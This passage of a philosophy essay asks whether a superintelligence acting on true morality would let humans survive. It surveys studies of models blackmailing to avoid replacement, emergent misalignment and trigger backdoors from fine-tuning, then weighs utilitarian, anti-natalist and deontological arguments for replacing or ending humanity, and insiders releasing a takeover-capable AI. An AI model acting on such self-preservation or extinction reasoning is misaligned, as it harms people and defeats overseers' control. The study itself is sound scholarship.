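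Critics object that the scenarios were contrived, and Lynch and colleagues acknowledge this. The researchers left the model few other ways to avoid replacement and put the damaging information where it would find it, whereas a real office rarely presents such a clear choice. The models may also have recognised a test and played along. However, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. This is some evidence that it wasn't just playing along, although what a model writes about its situation may not reliably show whether it is treating that situation as real.

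Later work at Anthropic partly supports the critics. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories usually do. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the model was more like an actor improvising a villain than a person overcoming his conscience. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model playing a villain can still do real harm if it controls a real email account.

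Newer models do much better on these tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios, and in situations unlike those it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of the workplace scenarios with four models, and none of the 48 attempts included the harmful act. The researchers think every developer's training now covers these scenarios because they have been public for so long, so the result is weak evidence of how models would handle unfamiliar temptations.

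### Changing conduct by training

Models that could explain what was wrong with blackmail still went on to do it, which Kutasov and colleagues attribute to a gap in training. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to use. This had been good enough for models that mainly chatted. It did not carry over well to models that could send emails and take other actions, so a model could learn to discuss ethics well before it learnt to act ethically.

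Researchers can also deliberately make a model behave worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

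Betley and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. It gave hostile answers when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. Whatever the model had learnt about ethics was stored in the same network in both cases, but whether it behaved decently depended on a short piece of text.

Two follow-ups suggest that the damage can be separate from a model's competence. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used bad medical advice and other harmful data to train small models that gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent. Coherence is not the same as general ability, but a model that had simply broken down would not have it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred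 harmless examples could restore good behaviour. The model probably knew ordinary morality all along, and training changed whether it used that knowledge, since it is hard to believe that a model could forget morality and relearn it from so few examples.

Reblitz-Richardson's experiments tested models that nobody had deliberately trained to behave badly. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each took the same Llama-3.1 model, already trained on an enormous amount of text, and trained it further in their own way. Meta's version acted against its own judgement under temptation. The test detected no such gap between judgement and action in Ai2's version, Tulu 3, or in Qwen2.5-7B or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Since Meta's and Ai2's versions shared their initial training, that training alone cannot have determined whether they would do what they judged right.

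These results are roughly what Hume's followers would predict, because a system that has moral information seems to need something else to act on it, and training can add or remove that something. But many of the statements made by the model trained on insecure code became appalling too, so it wasn't simply failing to act on good judgements that it still stated. The effects of training on bad code were also surprisingly general. A defender of Railton, who thinks that moral sensitivity may be hard to separate from other kinds of learning, could point out that the model connected deceiving a programmer with enslaving humanity, and did so only when the code served no innocent purpose. This suggests that its good behaviour in different areas has a common source, though training on a narrow task could disable that source without making the model incoherent.

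### When better reasoning improves conduct

Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence that moral reasoning and good conduct can improve together. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Then they trained it on different kinds of example:

| What the training examples contained | Misbehaviour afterwards |
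|---|---|
| An AI that resists a similar temptation | 15% |
| An AI that resists it and explains the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| An AI that gives a user thoughtful advice about the user's own dilemma | about 1% |

The first two kinds of example show the same good behaviour, so most of the improvement came from adding the reasons. In the last row's examples, the AI faces no temptation and takes no action. Surprisingly, training on them worked as well on the tests as training on a set about 28 times as large in which an AI resists temptation and explains why, and it worked better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles for it, misbehaviour was 19%.

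This is evidence against the idea that ethical understanding and conduct are unrelated in today's models, but it is weaker evidence that understanding *produces* good conduct. The examples may have taught Claude Sonnet 4 what sort of character to play, and stories about admirable AIs also improved its behaviour. The model was also given the reasons rather than working them out itself. People at Anthropic chose principles they approved of, used them to write the examples and trained the model to imitate the result. They are also assessing their own company's product, although they are frank about its earlier failures.

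Reasoning before acting can also help. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama less often did what they had judged wrong when they first reasoned about what was at stake. But in scenarios where following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning made OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to follow the rule. Reasoning seems to have brought these models' actions closer to the rule they were given, which protects people only if the rule is a good one.

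Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are more consistent. Among the 16 models with a score on a standard capability index, Mahajan and colleagues found that stronger models' stated values matched their choices better, with a correlation of 0.58. But the relation was clear in only one of the three versions of the test, in which models could decline to answer the abstract questions but had to choose in the dilemmas. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, and attribute this largely to developers' safety training efforts. If they are right, capability and good behaviour rise together largely because the companies that build the strongest models also train them to behave well.

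### What people expect of clever machines

Most people seem to expect intelligence to make a machine morally good. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one, people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whose intelligence suddenly rose from very low to superhuman. The researchers told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever these were.

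Participants expected the increase in intelligence to improve the agent's understanding of moral norms, which is fairly reasonable, but also to make it care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. This second effect was about twice as large for OmegaAI as for Tom (1.07 standard deviations against 0.56), even though humans arguably have more reason to become kinder as they become cleverer, because they depend on one another's cooperation. Myers and Everett got similar answers when they asked another group directly what the increase in intelligence would change. That group also expected the smarter AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

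These studies measure what people believe about machines, so they are not evidence about whether intelligent machines are moral. They may help explain why the argument that a superintelligence would be good appeals to so many people. They also suggest that people could trust intelligent models too readily. Someone who has used only carefully trained models may have noticed that the more intelligent ones behave better, and may then trust an intelligent model whose developer skipped that training.

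### Is a model's statement a moral judgement?

All of this research compares what models do with what they state, but some philosophers deny that the models' statements are moral judgements. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) argues that current language models don't reason morally, because they produce sentences that look like moral judgements by predicting the next word and can't work out for themselves which principles they ought to follow. He also denies that refusing harmful requests under constraints imposed by developers amounts to intending to do right.

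The point about predicting words is not very convincing by itself. Lu is willing to credit AlphaGo with insight into Go, although it picks whichever move it calculates is most likely to win, because he judges a system by what it can do, however it does it. By that standard, we would have to test whether a model can derive and revise principles, not just describe how it generates text. Kutasov and colleagues' results don't settle this, since a model could learn to reproduce good moral reasoning without being able to derive any principle its developers had not given it.

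If Lu is right, a model that condemns blackmail and then commits it is not a counterexample to motivational internalism, because it never judged that blackmail was wrong. As Dung points out about superintelligence, a machine that isn't moved by its moral statements is no safer if those statements aren't real judgements. The experiments are therefore relevant to safety even if they aren't evidence about internalism, because they show that a system can identify wrong acts and explain why they are wrong, yet still perform them.

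It is harder to say what these experiments imply about a superintelligence. A defender of the motivation premise can reply that today's models have learnt which acts people call wrong, while a superintelligence would understand why those acts are wrong, and that this understanding would motivate it to act well. None of the experiments tests that claim, because nobody has a machine that knows the moral truth or a way to check whether it does. The defender gets some support from the finding that reasons improved Claude's conduct much more than examples of good behaviour alone did. But Claude met those reasons in training meant to make it good, and they might have a quite different effect on a machine that discovered them on its own while pursuing some other goal.

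## Would humans survive if utilitarianism were true?

If a superintelligence knew the moral truth and always acted on it, human survival would depend on what morality requires. Total utilitarianism is a good theory to test first because it is precise enough to give an answer and some of the best-known arguments that a morally perfect machine would kill everyone rely on it. Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) defines it as the view that an act is right exactly when no other available act would lead to a greater sum of well-being, with negative well-being subtracted from positive. It makes no difference who has the well-being, what species they belong to or when they live.

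This definition does not mention killing. Utilitarians usually have plenty of reasons not to kill, since the victim loses happy years, friends grieve and other people become afraid. But these reasons all concern amounts of well-being, and gains elsewhere can make up for the losses. The theory treats people rather like bottles of wine, in that the total amount of wine matters but not which bottle holds it.

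Suppose 1,000 people on an island would each enjoy another 40 years of life at 5 units of well-being a year, or 200,000 units in all. Somebody could kill them all painlessly and create 1,000 new people who would each enjoy 40 years at 6 units a year, or 240,000 in all. If these are the only options, utilitarianism implies that the killing is right. But if the island had room for everyone, keeping the old inhabitants and adding the new ones would be better still, at 440,000 units. Utilitarians therefore have reason to replace people only when the old and the new compete for something, such as land or energy. For a superintelligence that could turn any matter into happy beings, almost everything would be scarce.

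Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because it seems to allow painlessly killing everyone alive, provided that equally happy people replace them. Some utilitarians welcome the idea of successors. Torbjörn Tännsjö pictures a night sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot, and thinks we should let such beings replace us if they could live far better lives than ours. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful replacement in mind.

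### Hedonium

Häggström borrows his example, in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). If only pleasure is good, a machine that always does what is right ought to turn whatever it can into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure. Humans are a poor arrangement by comparison, because our brains evolved to help us survive and reproduce, and our bodies need farms, houses and sleep. The machine could get more pleasure out of the matter and energy we use, so it ought to take them, and we would die.

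In his *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, Bostrom described how a machine might maximize pleasure. It could first make computronium, which is matter arranged to be as good as possible at computing, and then use it to run digital minds in a state of euphoria. If computations can't feel pleasure and only living tissue can, the best arrangement of matter might instead be vats of contented brain tissue. Whole human beings would still be an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

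Human bodies make up less than a ten-trillionth of Earth's mass, so the machine would gain little by using them as raw material. It would gain much more from the ground we live on and the sunlight that grows our food. Knutsson lists several ways a machine with utilitarian values might kill us. It could use us as fuel, kill us because we might interfere with its plans, or take so many resources that we starved.

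Bostrom is reluctant to make this sacrifice and proposes a compromise. The machine would turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but set aside one galaxy, the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. A hundred billion galaxies of hedonium would remain, so the reserve would reduce the possible pleasure by only about one part in 10¹¹. The same fraction of the world's annual economic output is about a thousand dollars.

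A strict utilitarian would still refuse, because a universe with the reserve contains less pleasure than a universe without it. If we kept only the solar system, the loss would fall to about one part in 10²², assuming about 10¹¹ stars per galaxy, but the machine would still have to refuse unless leaving us alone produced at least as much pleasure.

Bostrom admits that anyone who prefers the reserve does not give acting rightly absolute priority, but he thinks they can still give morality great weight. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, doubts that they can. He argues that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so the hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant. He supposes that the reserve would hold 10²⁴ thriving beings, while the same galaxy without a reserve could hold 10⁴⁵ beings who were even happier. Choosing the reserve would then prevent 10²¹ happier lives for each life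 in it. He compares pointing to the other galaxies to excusing a murder on the grounds that more than 7 billion people are still alive. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve and objects only that someone who takes utilitarianism seriously can't call that choice a small moral lapse.

This seems right about total utilitarianism, on which a unit of pleasure is worth the same however much pleasure already exists. Bostrom's talk of fractions would make more sense if extra pleasure became less valuable as the total grew, but that is a different theory. Humans might choose the reserve if they could decide what a machine should want, but a machine that always did what is right would not set it aside. Total utilitarianism implies that the reserve is wrong, so people who wanted it would have to build a machine that was slightly immoral by that standard.

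### Minds that gain more from the same resources

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) makes it harder to escape this conclusion by denying that pleasure is the only good. It discusses super-beneficiaries, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Robert Nozick imagined such a being, which he called a utility monster, in a 1974 objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains so much from whatever others give up that utilitarianism seems to require us all to sacrifice ourselves to it.

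Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human lives, but pointed out that a large enough population could contain as much total wellbeing. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could have both much better lives than humans and a much larger population. Anyone with enough hardware could copy such minds quickly, and the copies would not need food or housing. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, using it for digital minds would support 120 times as much life.

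Each of these lives might also be better. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution left human pleasures weaker than they could be. A few moments in a fire can end someone's chances of having more children, whereas no single meal affects those chances nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Designers could build minds that felt pleasures as intense as the pain of the worst torture and never got bored of them.

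Digital minds would have similar advantages on other theories of well-being. If well-being is getting what one wants, designers could create minds whose only desire is already satisfied, such as the desire that there be at least fourteen stars. If it is achievement, friendship, knowledge and virtue, a digital mind could pursue ever more elaborate projects without getting discouraged, have more and deeper friendships than we can, and never do anything wrong. Shulman and Bostrom also think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of exactly human size made the best use of resources.

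Shulman and Bostrom write that once such beings exist, a simple utilitarian has to conclude that we ought to give them everything and let humanity die out if we are no longer useful. They don't endorse this conclusion.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the 2020 paper conflates two possibilities: that one digital mind might gain more than one human from the same resources, and that digital minds might count for more collectively because there are so many of them. The distinction makes no difference to a total utilitarian, who only adds up welfare, but it matters to someone who thinks that many small gains to different beings can't outweigh one person's life. She could resist the claims of a huge population of moderately happy machines, but would find it harder to resist the claim of a single machine that stood to lose far more than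 she did.

### Destroying the world to end suffering

Some people think that utilitarians should care less about creating happiness and more about preventing misery. Karl Popper suggested aiming at the least avoidable suffering for all. Strict negative utilitarianism turns this into a complete moral theory, on which the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering and happiness doesn't count.

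In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If people go on living, some will certainly suffer, and using the weapon would prevent that suffering. Negative utilitarianism therefore seems to make it the ruler's duty to use the weapon, even if the only suffering left in the world were an occasional mild headache.

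Philosophers still treat this as the standard objection to negative utilitarianism. Tabatabaei (2026) reassesses it in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World*. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to avoid a duty to end all sentient life by basing the theory on needs instead of pleasure and pain.

Knutsson, who is sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, replies that traditional utilitarians have no business using Smart's objection, because their own theory has a parallel problem. Suppose that an AI can do one of three things:

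| Option | Pleasure | Suffering | Pleasure minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave humanity alone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and create a larger, happier population | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Both a negative utilitarian AI and a traditional utilitarian AI would kill everyone. The negative utilitarian AI would then create nobody, while the traditional one would create the larger population, although this leads to more suffering than leaving humanity alone. Traditional utilitarians would also want to replace the inhabitants of a paradise free of suffering if others could be slightly happier there.

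Knutsson goes further and finds the traditional version *more* objectionable. He argues that we often accept killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder, whereas killing people to make room for happier ones seems indefensible. This comparison supports negative utilitarianism less than he suggests, because the officer shoots someone who is threatening others, while most of the people Smart's ruler would kill threaten nobody. Still, Knutsson needs only the weaker claim that the traditional version is at least as objectionable, and he makes a good case for that.

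He also points out that it is hard to say how often, in practice, either theory would recommend killing everyone. If humans disappeared, wild animals would go on suffering, and another species that could suffer might evolve and spread through space. A negative utilitarian dictator with a stock of deadly germs ought to worry about that, but a superintelligence would have less reason to, since it could also end animal life and leave machines behind to stop life from evolving again.

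### A benevolent machine that wants us to stop

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes how an AI might reach a similar conclusion out of kindness. The superintelligence he imagines respects our interests and starts from the values we gave it, including happiness. People accept it as an authority on ethics because it reasons about ethics better than they do.

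The machine studies us and finds that animals and humans suffer far more than they realise, and that their lives almost never contain as much good as bad. It also finds that we think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier. It infers that we unknowingly rank preventing suffering above creating joy. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth. It thinks we can't see this because evolution has given us an "existence bias" that makes us cling to life whether or not life is good for us.

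Metzinger says that this is not a prediction, and that the claim about how much we suffer may be false. He doesn't believe in moral facts, so his machine is making our own values consistent rather than discovering moral truths. But a moral realist could tell the same story about a machine that discovered that suffering matters most.

The machine's conclusion is a form of anti-natalism, the view that coming into existence is bad, which David Benatar has defended for human beings. Metzinger notes that anti-natalists generally don't want to kill anyone and would have people stop having children. The machine might therefore try to persuade us to die out peacefully. Metzinger expects people to go to war with it instead.

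Even if the machine's measurements are correct, its reasoning has a gap. Someone can think it more urgent to treat an injured man than to entertain a healthy one without thinking that preventing suffering always comes first. They can still believe that a long and happy life is worth some toothache. Existence bias doesn't show that life is bad either. If evolution would have made us love life whether or not it was good, then our loving it is poor evidence that life is good, but the machine would still need separate evidence that life is bad.

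A utilitarian AI could try to exterminate humanity even if it weren't a negative utilitarian. Häggström imagines a machine that weighs pleasure and suffering equally and discovers that every sentient being's life contains more suffering than pleasure. The best achievable total would then be zero, in a world without sentient beings, so the machine would try to exterminate us all. He sees no reason why evolution couldn't have left us with false beliefs about how happy we are.

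Metzinger mentions a more hopeful possibility, in which the AI changes our brains so that our lives become worth living. A traditional utilitarian machine would prefer this to a lifeless world, but it would prefer hedonium to either. A strict negative utilitarian machine would prefer changing our brains to a lifeless world only if the change removed all suffering.

### Replies that depend on the circumstances

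Some utilitarians answer that nobody should calculate whom to kill. People are biased and bad at predicting consequences, so R. M. Hare thought we would do more good by training ourselves to follow ordinary moral rules. Knutsson objects that this leaves the theory's standard of right and wrong unchanged, so killing everyone could still be right. The utilitarian reply is particularly weak for a superintelligence, which would have much less need for rules of thumb.

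The benefits of cooperation give a utilitarian AI better reasons to spare us. People who expect an AI to kill them will try to stop it, so an AI that needs their help, or might lose a fight with them, does better by compromising. This protects humans only while they have something to offer or can do damage. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about theories that base morality on bargaining. Such theories might entitle humans to a large share of resources while they are powerful, but they come close to implying that might makes right.

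A utilitarian AI that had nothing to fear from humans might still have a reason to spare them. Knutsson describes an argument that relies on a controversial view of rational choice, on which an agent should treat its own decision as evidence of how similar agents elsewhere will decide. If the universe is very large, it may contain many such agents, some with quite different values. An AI that decided to wipe out the inhabitants of its planet would then have to expect other powerful agents to be equally ruthless towards things it cares about. This might save us, but our survival would depend on the size of the universe and on how many of its inhabitants think alike.

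Moral uncertainty seems more promising. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: give everything to humans, give everything to super-beneficiaries, or give super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, the third is about 99.99% as good as the second. For ordinary humans, it may be more than 90% as good as the first, because there would be so much more wealth to share. Someone unsure which view is correct can choose the third policy, which gives up very little on either view and avoids a disaster on both. If there are a hundred billion galaxies to divide, humans would still get ten million.

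But an uncertain agent won't necessarily compromise. Suppose it gives total utilitarianism only a 1% chance of being true. If it multiplies the value at stake by the probability, Häggström's 10²¹ happier lives for each life in the reserve still count as 10¹⁹, so the utilitarian view easily outweighs the alternatives. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling uncertainty lead to this result, though they find it more plausible that one should set something aside for existing humans.

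Moral uncertainty also can't support the argument that a good superintelligence would be safe, because that argument assumes the machine knows the moral truth. If utilitarianism is true and the machine knows it, the machine has no reason to hedge against other moral theories. In that case, we would be safer with a machine that was less certain about morality.

Humans and machines could agree on the compromise while both were still uncertain who would end up in charge. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is making it last once digital minds greatly outnumber us. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. This might work, but those minds would protect us because somebody had designed them to care about the compromise, whereas a strict utilitarian would break it as soon as doing so increased total well-being.

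### Replies that change the theory

Other philosophers deny that we have any reason to create happy beings. Jan Narveson's slogan is that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On such person-affecting views, only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever we do, give us reasons. Nobody is worse off if hedonium is never created, so a machine that held such a view would have no reason to kill anyone to make it.

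This protects living people from merely possible successors in principle, no matter how many there could be or how happy they would be. It doesn't protect them from super-beneficiaries that already exist, whose interests count like anyone else's. Nicholas Agar concluded that we have reason not to create such beings, since they would have a stronger claim than ours to scarce resources. But if a company created them anyway, a machine that added up everyone's interests might have to let us starve.

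The person-affecting view also does little to protect our descendants. It holds that people who are never born have no interests, so an AI that made everyone infertile would wrong only those who wanted children or cared about the future. A strict version also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which is why most people reject it.

Many philosophers instead accept a procreation asymmetry: there is strong reason not to create miserable lives, but little or no reason to create happy ones. This removes the case for hedonium but strengthens Metzinger's argument. Some people in every generation have miserable lives, and if other people's happy lives do nothing to justify creating the miserable ones, it begins to look wrong to have another generation.

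Pluralism, the view that several different things are good, protects humans less than one might expect, because digital minds could probably surpass us in knowledge, achievement and friendship as well as in pleasure. Knutsson describes a pluralist who values beauty and courage alongside well-being. She might still have to replace the world with a happier and more beautiful one, if she could do it courageously.

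Adding fairness doesn't obviously save us either. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone an equal basic income, including digital minds that copy themselves rapidly. As the population grew, each payment would shrink until it was too small for a human to live on, though still enough to keep a digital mind running.

A pluralist could protect humanity in principle by adding a good that only humans can provide, such as the value of the human species itself, and holding that no amount of other goods could make up for its loss. She could also claim that variety matters, or that each good becomes less valuable the more of it there is. The machine would then have reason to keep some humans, much as a museum has reason to keep more than one kind of painting. But it might need only a few humans, or recordings of them might be enough.

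### Utilitarians at AI companies

These theories could also endanger humans through the people who build AI, whether or not a machine would discover them on its own. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many influential employees of AI companies are utilitarians or lean that way, and that the American public should regard this as a serious "insider threat". The essay grants that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction, but warns that they may one day have to choose between protecting humans and protecting an enormous amount of future well-being.

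Suppose voters decide to keep humans in charge of everything. A utilitarian employee might think this would waste most of the future's potential and be tempted to release an AI that could take over. If human control would lead to a future worth 1 unit, and AI control to a future worth 1,000 units with a 50% chance of human extinction, a total utilitarian would prefer AI control, and the risk of extinction would hardly affect the calculation.

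The evidence that people in the industry think like this is thin. The essay cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior and the universe better without us. He estimates that another 5% think AI will be fitter to survive and that we should accept this. These figures are Critch's guesses, and someone can think AI will be morally superior without being a utilitarian. Much of the essay's evidence about particular companies concerns which people once shared a house or married each other.

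It has better evidence that some utilitarians want to give AI more control. It quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who favours handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. This reassures humans only if the survival premise is true, and that premise would be false if total utilitarianism were correct.

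Utilitarians can reply that the essay treats their theory's most extreme implication as their plan. Those unsure of the theory have good reason to prefer Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, and even those certain of it should be wary of a hasty takeover, because if the new machines turned out not to be conscious, the universe could be left without any happiness. AI Frontiers answers that the compromise would leave humans in a terrarium, and that utilitarians forced to choose would almost certainly choose the AIs. The terrarium could be ten million galaxies, but it is hard to deny that a strict utilitarian would make that choice.

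The essay instead recommends "Eigenism", the view that each individual should weight others' well-being by how closely those others are connected to that individual. This fits the way parents treat their children. It is less clear that Eigenism would make an AI safe, since an AI might be more closely connected to other AIs than to us.

### When ordinary judgement goes too far

A machine might also reach these conclusions without being taught a theory. Most people would rescue a child from a burning house before a hamster, and think it acceptable to build a hospital where some voles live. Asked why, they may say that humans understand more, feel more deeply and have richer lives. An AI could learn from thousands of such judgements that beings with greater capacities matter more. It would then agree with us about every familiar case, because humans have the greatest capacities in all of them.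 But if it could create beings whose capacities exceeded ours as much as ours exceed a vole's, the same principle would imply that it should build over us.

We can call this the problem of moral extension. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Shulman and Bostrom discuss, defends part of the reasoning behind it. He thinks that moral status depends on psychological capacities and comes in degrees, so some possible beings would have a higher status than ours. Others hold that humans already have full moral status and nothing can exceed it. On that view, a superior being would not count for more than a human, but a machine maximizing the number of beings with full status might mass-produce whichever ones required the fewest resources. We could also teach the machine a rule that names humans, but we would then have to explain why that rule isn't just prejudice.

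Utilitarians explain the burning house differently. They would save the child first because she has more to lose and her parents would be devastated, not because her pain counts for more than an equal pain in a hamster. So they deny that cleverer beings matter more just because they are cleverer, although they would still favour beings who could be much happier than we are.

Utilitarians can also deny that the machine would be wrong to extend our principles this far. People once thought it obvious that their own race or nation counted for more, and those who benefited from that view were poor judges of it. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. On this view, a principle that is fatal to us could still be true, and our horror at it shows only that we favour ourselves. But utilitarians also rely on intuitions, such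 as the conviction that pain is bad whoever feels it. They need a reason to trust that conviction while dismissing the equally strong one that it would be wrong to kill everybody to make room for someone happier.

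## Would humans survive if morality consisted of duties and rights?

Suppose it would be wrong to kill everybody to make room for someone happier. Deontologists have a simple explanation. Each person has a right to life, so everyone else has a duty not to kill her, and that duty holds even if her death would increase total happiness. Kant thought the duty not to murder has no exceptions. If he was right, a superintelligence that always did its duty would never kill an innocent person, however many blissful minds it could run on the energy she uses. Because the duty protects each person separately, it would protect all 8 billion of us.

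This seems to be just what the survival premise needs. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) calls deontology perhaps the most popular moral theory among both professional ethicists and the general public. He cites a 2020 survey of philosophers, and reasons that most of the public is religious and that the ethics of the major religions is largely deontological. Researchers have begun trying to build deontology into machines. Yet D'Alessandro concludes that a powerful AI that followed one of the standard versions would be a "worryingly dangerous prospect".

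He is writing about an AI that people have given a deontological theory. That theory might be false, or the AI might misapply it. The survival premise is about a machine that obeys the *true* morality, so such mistakes don't count against the premise. But most of his arguments are about what the theories imply even when an agent applies them correctly.

### What a ban on killing leaves open

A machine that never killed anyone could still sterilise people, persuade them to stop having children, or stand by while they died out.

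Deontologists can object to forced sterilisation, because people have rights over their own bodies. But they may think these rights are weaker than the right to life, and a deontological theory could allow a very important aim to outweigh them while still forbidding murder. Persuasion doesn't seem to violate anyone's rights. Most deontologists also accept the doctrine of doing and allowing, according to which the reasons against causing a harm are stronger than the reasons against letting the same harm happen. This is why a surgeon may not cut up one patient to save three others with his organs, though a lifeguard may let one swimmer drown while she saves three. A machine that let us die out might have neglected a duty to help us, but deontologists usually think that duty has limits.

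Property rights leave another gap. D'Alessandro suggests that an AI could acquire much of what civilisation depends on and refuse to sell it except at prices so high that hardly anyone could afford to have children. Libertarians, who base morality on each person's ownership of herself, have some trouble objecting to this, though many would limit the rights of someone who owned all of a vital resource. In a forum discussion, D'Alessandro agreed that a powerful AI may be prone to unpredictable "rules-lawyering". This is a serious worry when people write the rules, but less so for a machine that knew the moral truth, since it would know what its duties really were.

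An absolute ban on killing is also hard to state when an act's results are uncertain. Almost any act has a tiny chance of killing someone, so a ban on every such risk would forbid nearly everything. A ban on only those acts with, say, more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing would set an arbitrary threshold and give no guidance when every option exceeds it. A machine that had to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction would find both forbidden and have no reason to prefer the thousand deaths. Philosophers have proposed solutions, but D'Alessandro says none has won wide acceptance.

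### Is it wrong to have children?

Kant's view also implies that one may not kill an innocent person even to save a million others. Many contemporary deontologists find this too strict. They say that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons for benefiting them, but not infinitely stronger. On this view, which D'Alessandro calls the harm-benefit asymmetry, it is wrong to kill one person to save one other, but it may be acceptable to kill one to save a million.

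A ban on killing that gives way when enough lives are at stake looks risky with a superintelligence. If the threshold were a million lives saved for each person killed, a machine could kill 8 billion people to save more than 8 × 10¹⁵ others, and D'Alessandro cites estimates that 10²³ or even 10³⁸ beings might exist in the future. But creating someone is different from saving her, and many deontologists accept the procreation asymmetry. They would not count creating hedonium or happy digital minds as saving lives, so on their view the machine could not justify killing us to create them.

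The same preference for avoiding harm creates a different danger. D'Alessandro sets it out in five steps:

1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will experience both pains and pleasures.
2. Causing pains is a way of harming, and causing pleasures is a way of benefiting.
3. Harmful acts are impermissible unless their benefits are dramatically greater than their harms.
4. The benefits of having a child are not dramatically greater than the harms, for the child one can expect to have.
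5. So it is impermissible to have a child.

Suppose a typical life contains 100 units of good and 40 of bad. A total utilitarian would favor creating it. But if harms count five times as much as benefits, the bad weighs 200 and creating it is wrong. If they count only twice as much, the bad weighs 80 and creating it is permissible. D'Alessandro considers weakening the asymmetry, but worries that the theory would start to look like one that simply aims at good results. By itself, a two-to-one rule would also let the surgeon kill one patient to save three. A deontologist could avoid this by weighting killing someone far more heavily than exposing her to the ordinary pains of life.

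David Benatar reached the same conclusion in 2006. As D'Alessandro summarises his argument, most human lives are very bad, so creating someone harms her impermissibly. Remaining childless is not bad in any respect, because it is right to avoid creating a bad life and not wrong to fail to create a good one. Benatar accepts that it would be better if humans became extinct and, other things being equal, better if this happened soon. In 2015 he added what he calls a misanthropic argument, based on the suffering and death that people cause. D'Alessandro's version works even if most lives are good, as long as they are not overwhelmingly good.

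Benatar's asymmetry is open to question. If the absence of happiness isn't bad because nobody exists to miss it, then the absence of suffering shouldn't be good, because nobody exists to enjoy the relief. Benatar's supporters can reply that we feel differently about the two. We might be relieved to learn that a distant planet had no miserable inhabitants, but hardly anyone would grieve that it had no happy ones.

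Even someone who shares those feelings can deny that procreation is wrong. She can hold that a child's future happiness gives nobody a reason to have the child, but that it still makes up for the suffering in the child's life. On this view, nobody has a duty to have children, but people who want them may have them. If happiness couldn't make up for suffering within one life, it would be wrong to create someone who would have eighty wonderful years and one toothache, which is very hard to believe.

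The five-step argument needs a different reply, because it lets enough happiness make up for suffering. One can object that step 3 is most plausible when the harm falls on one person and the benefit on another. Parents have their children vaccinated without asking whether the benefit is *dramatically* greater than the pain of the needle. A defender can answer that a vaccination protects a child from something worse, whereas a child nobody has conceived is in no danger. If a stranger broke your arm without asking and left you a fortune, you might still have a complaint even if you were better off.

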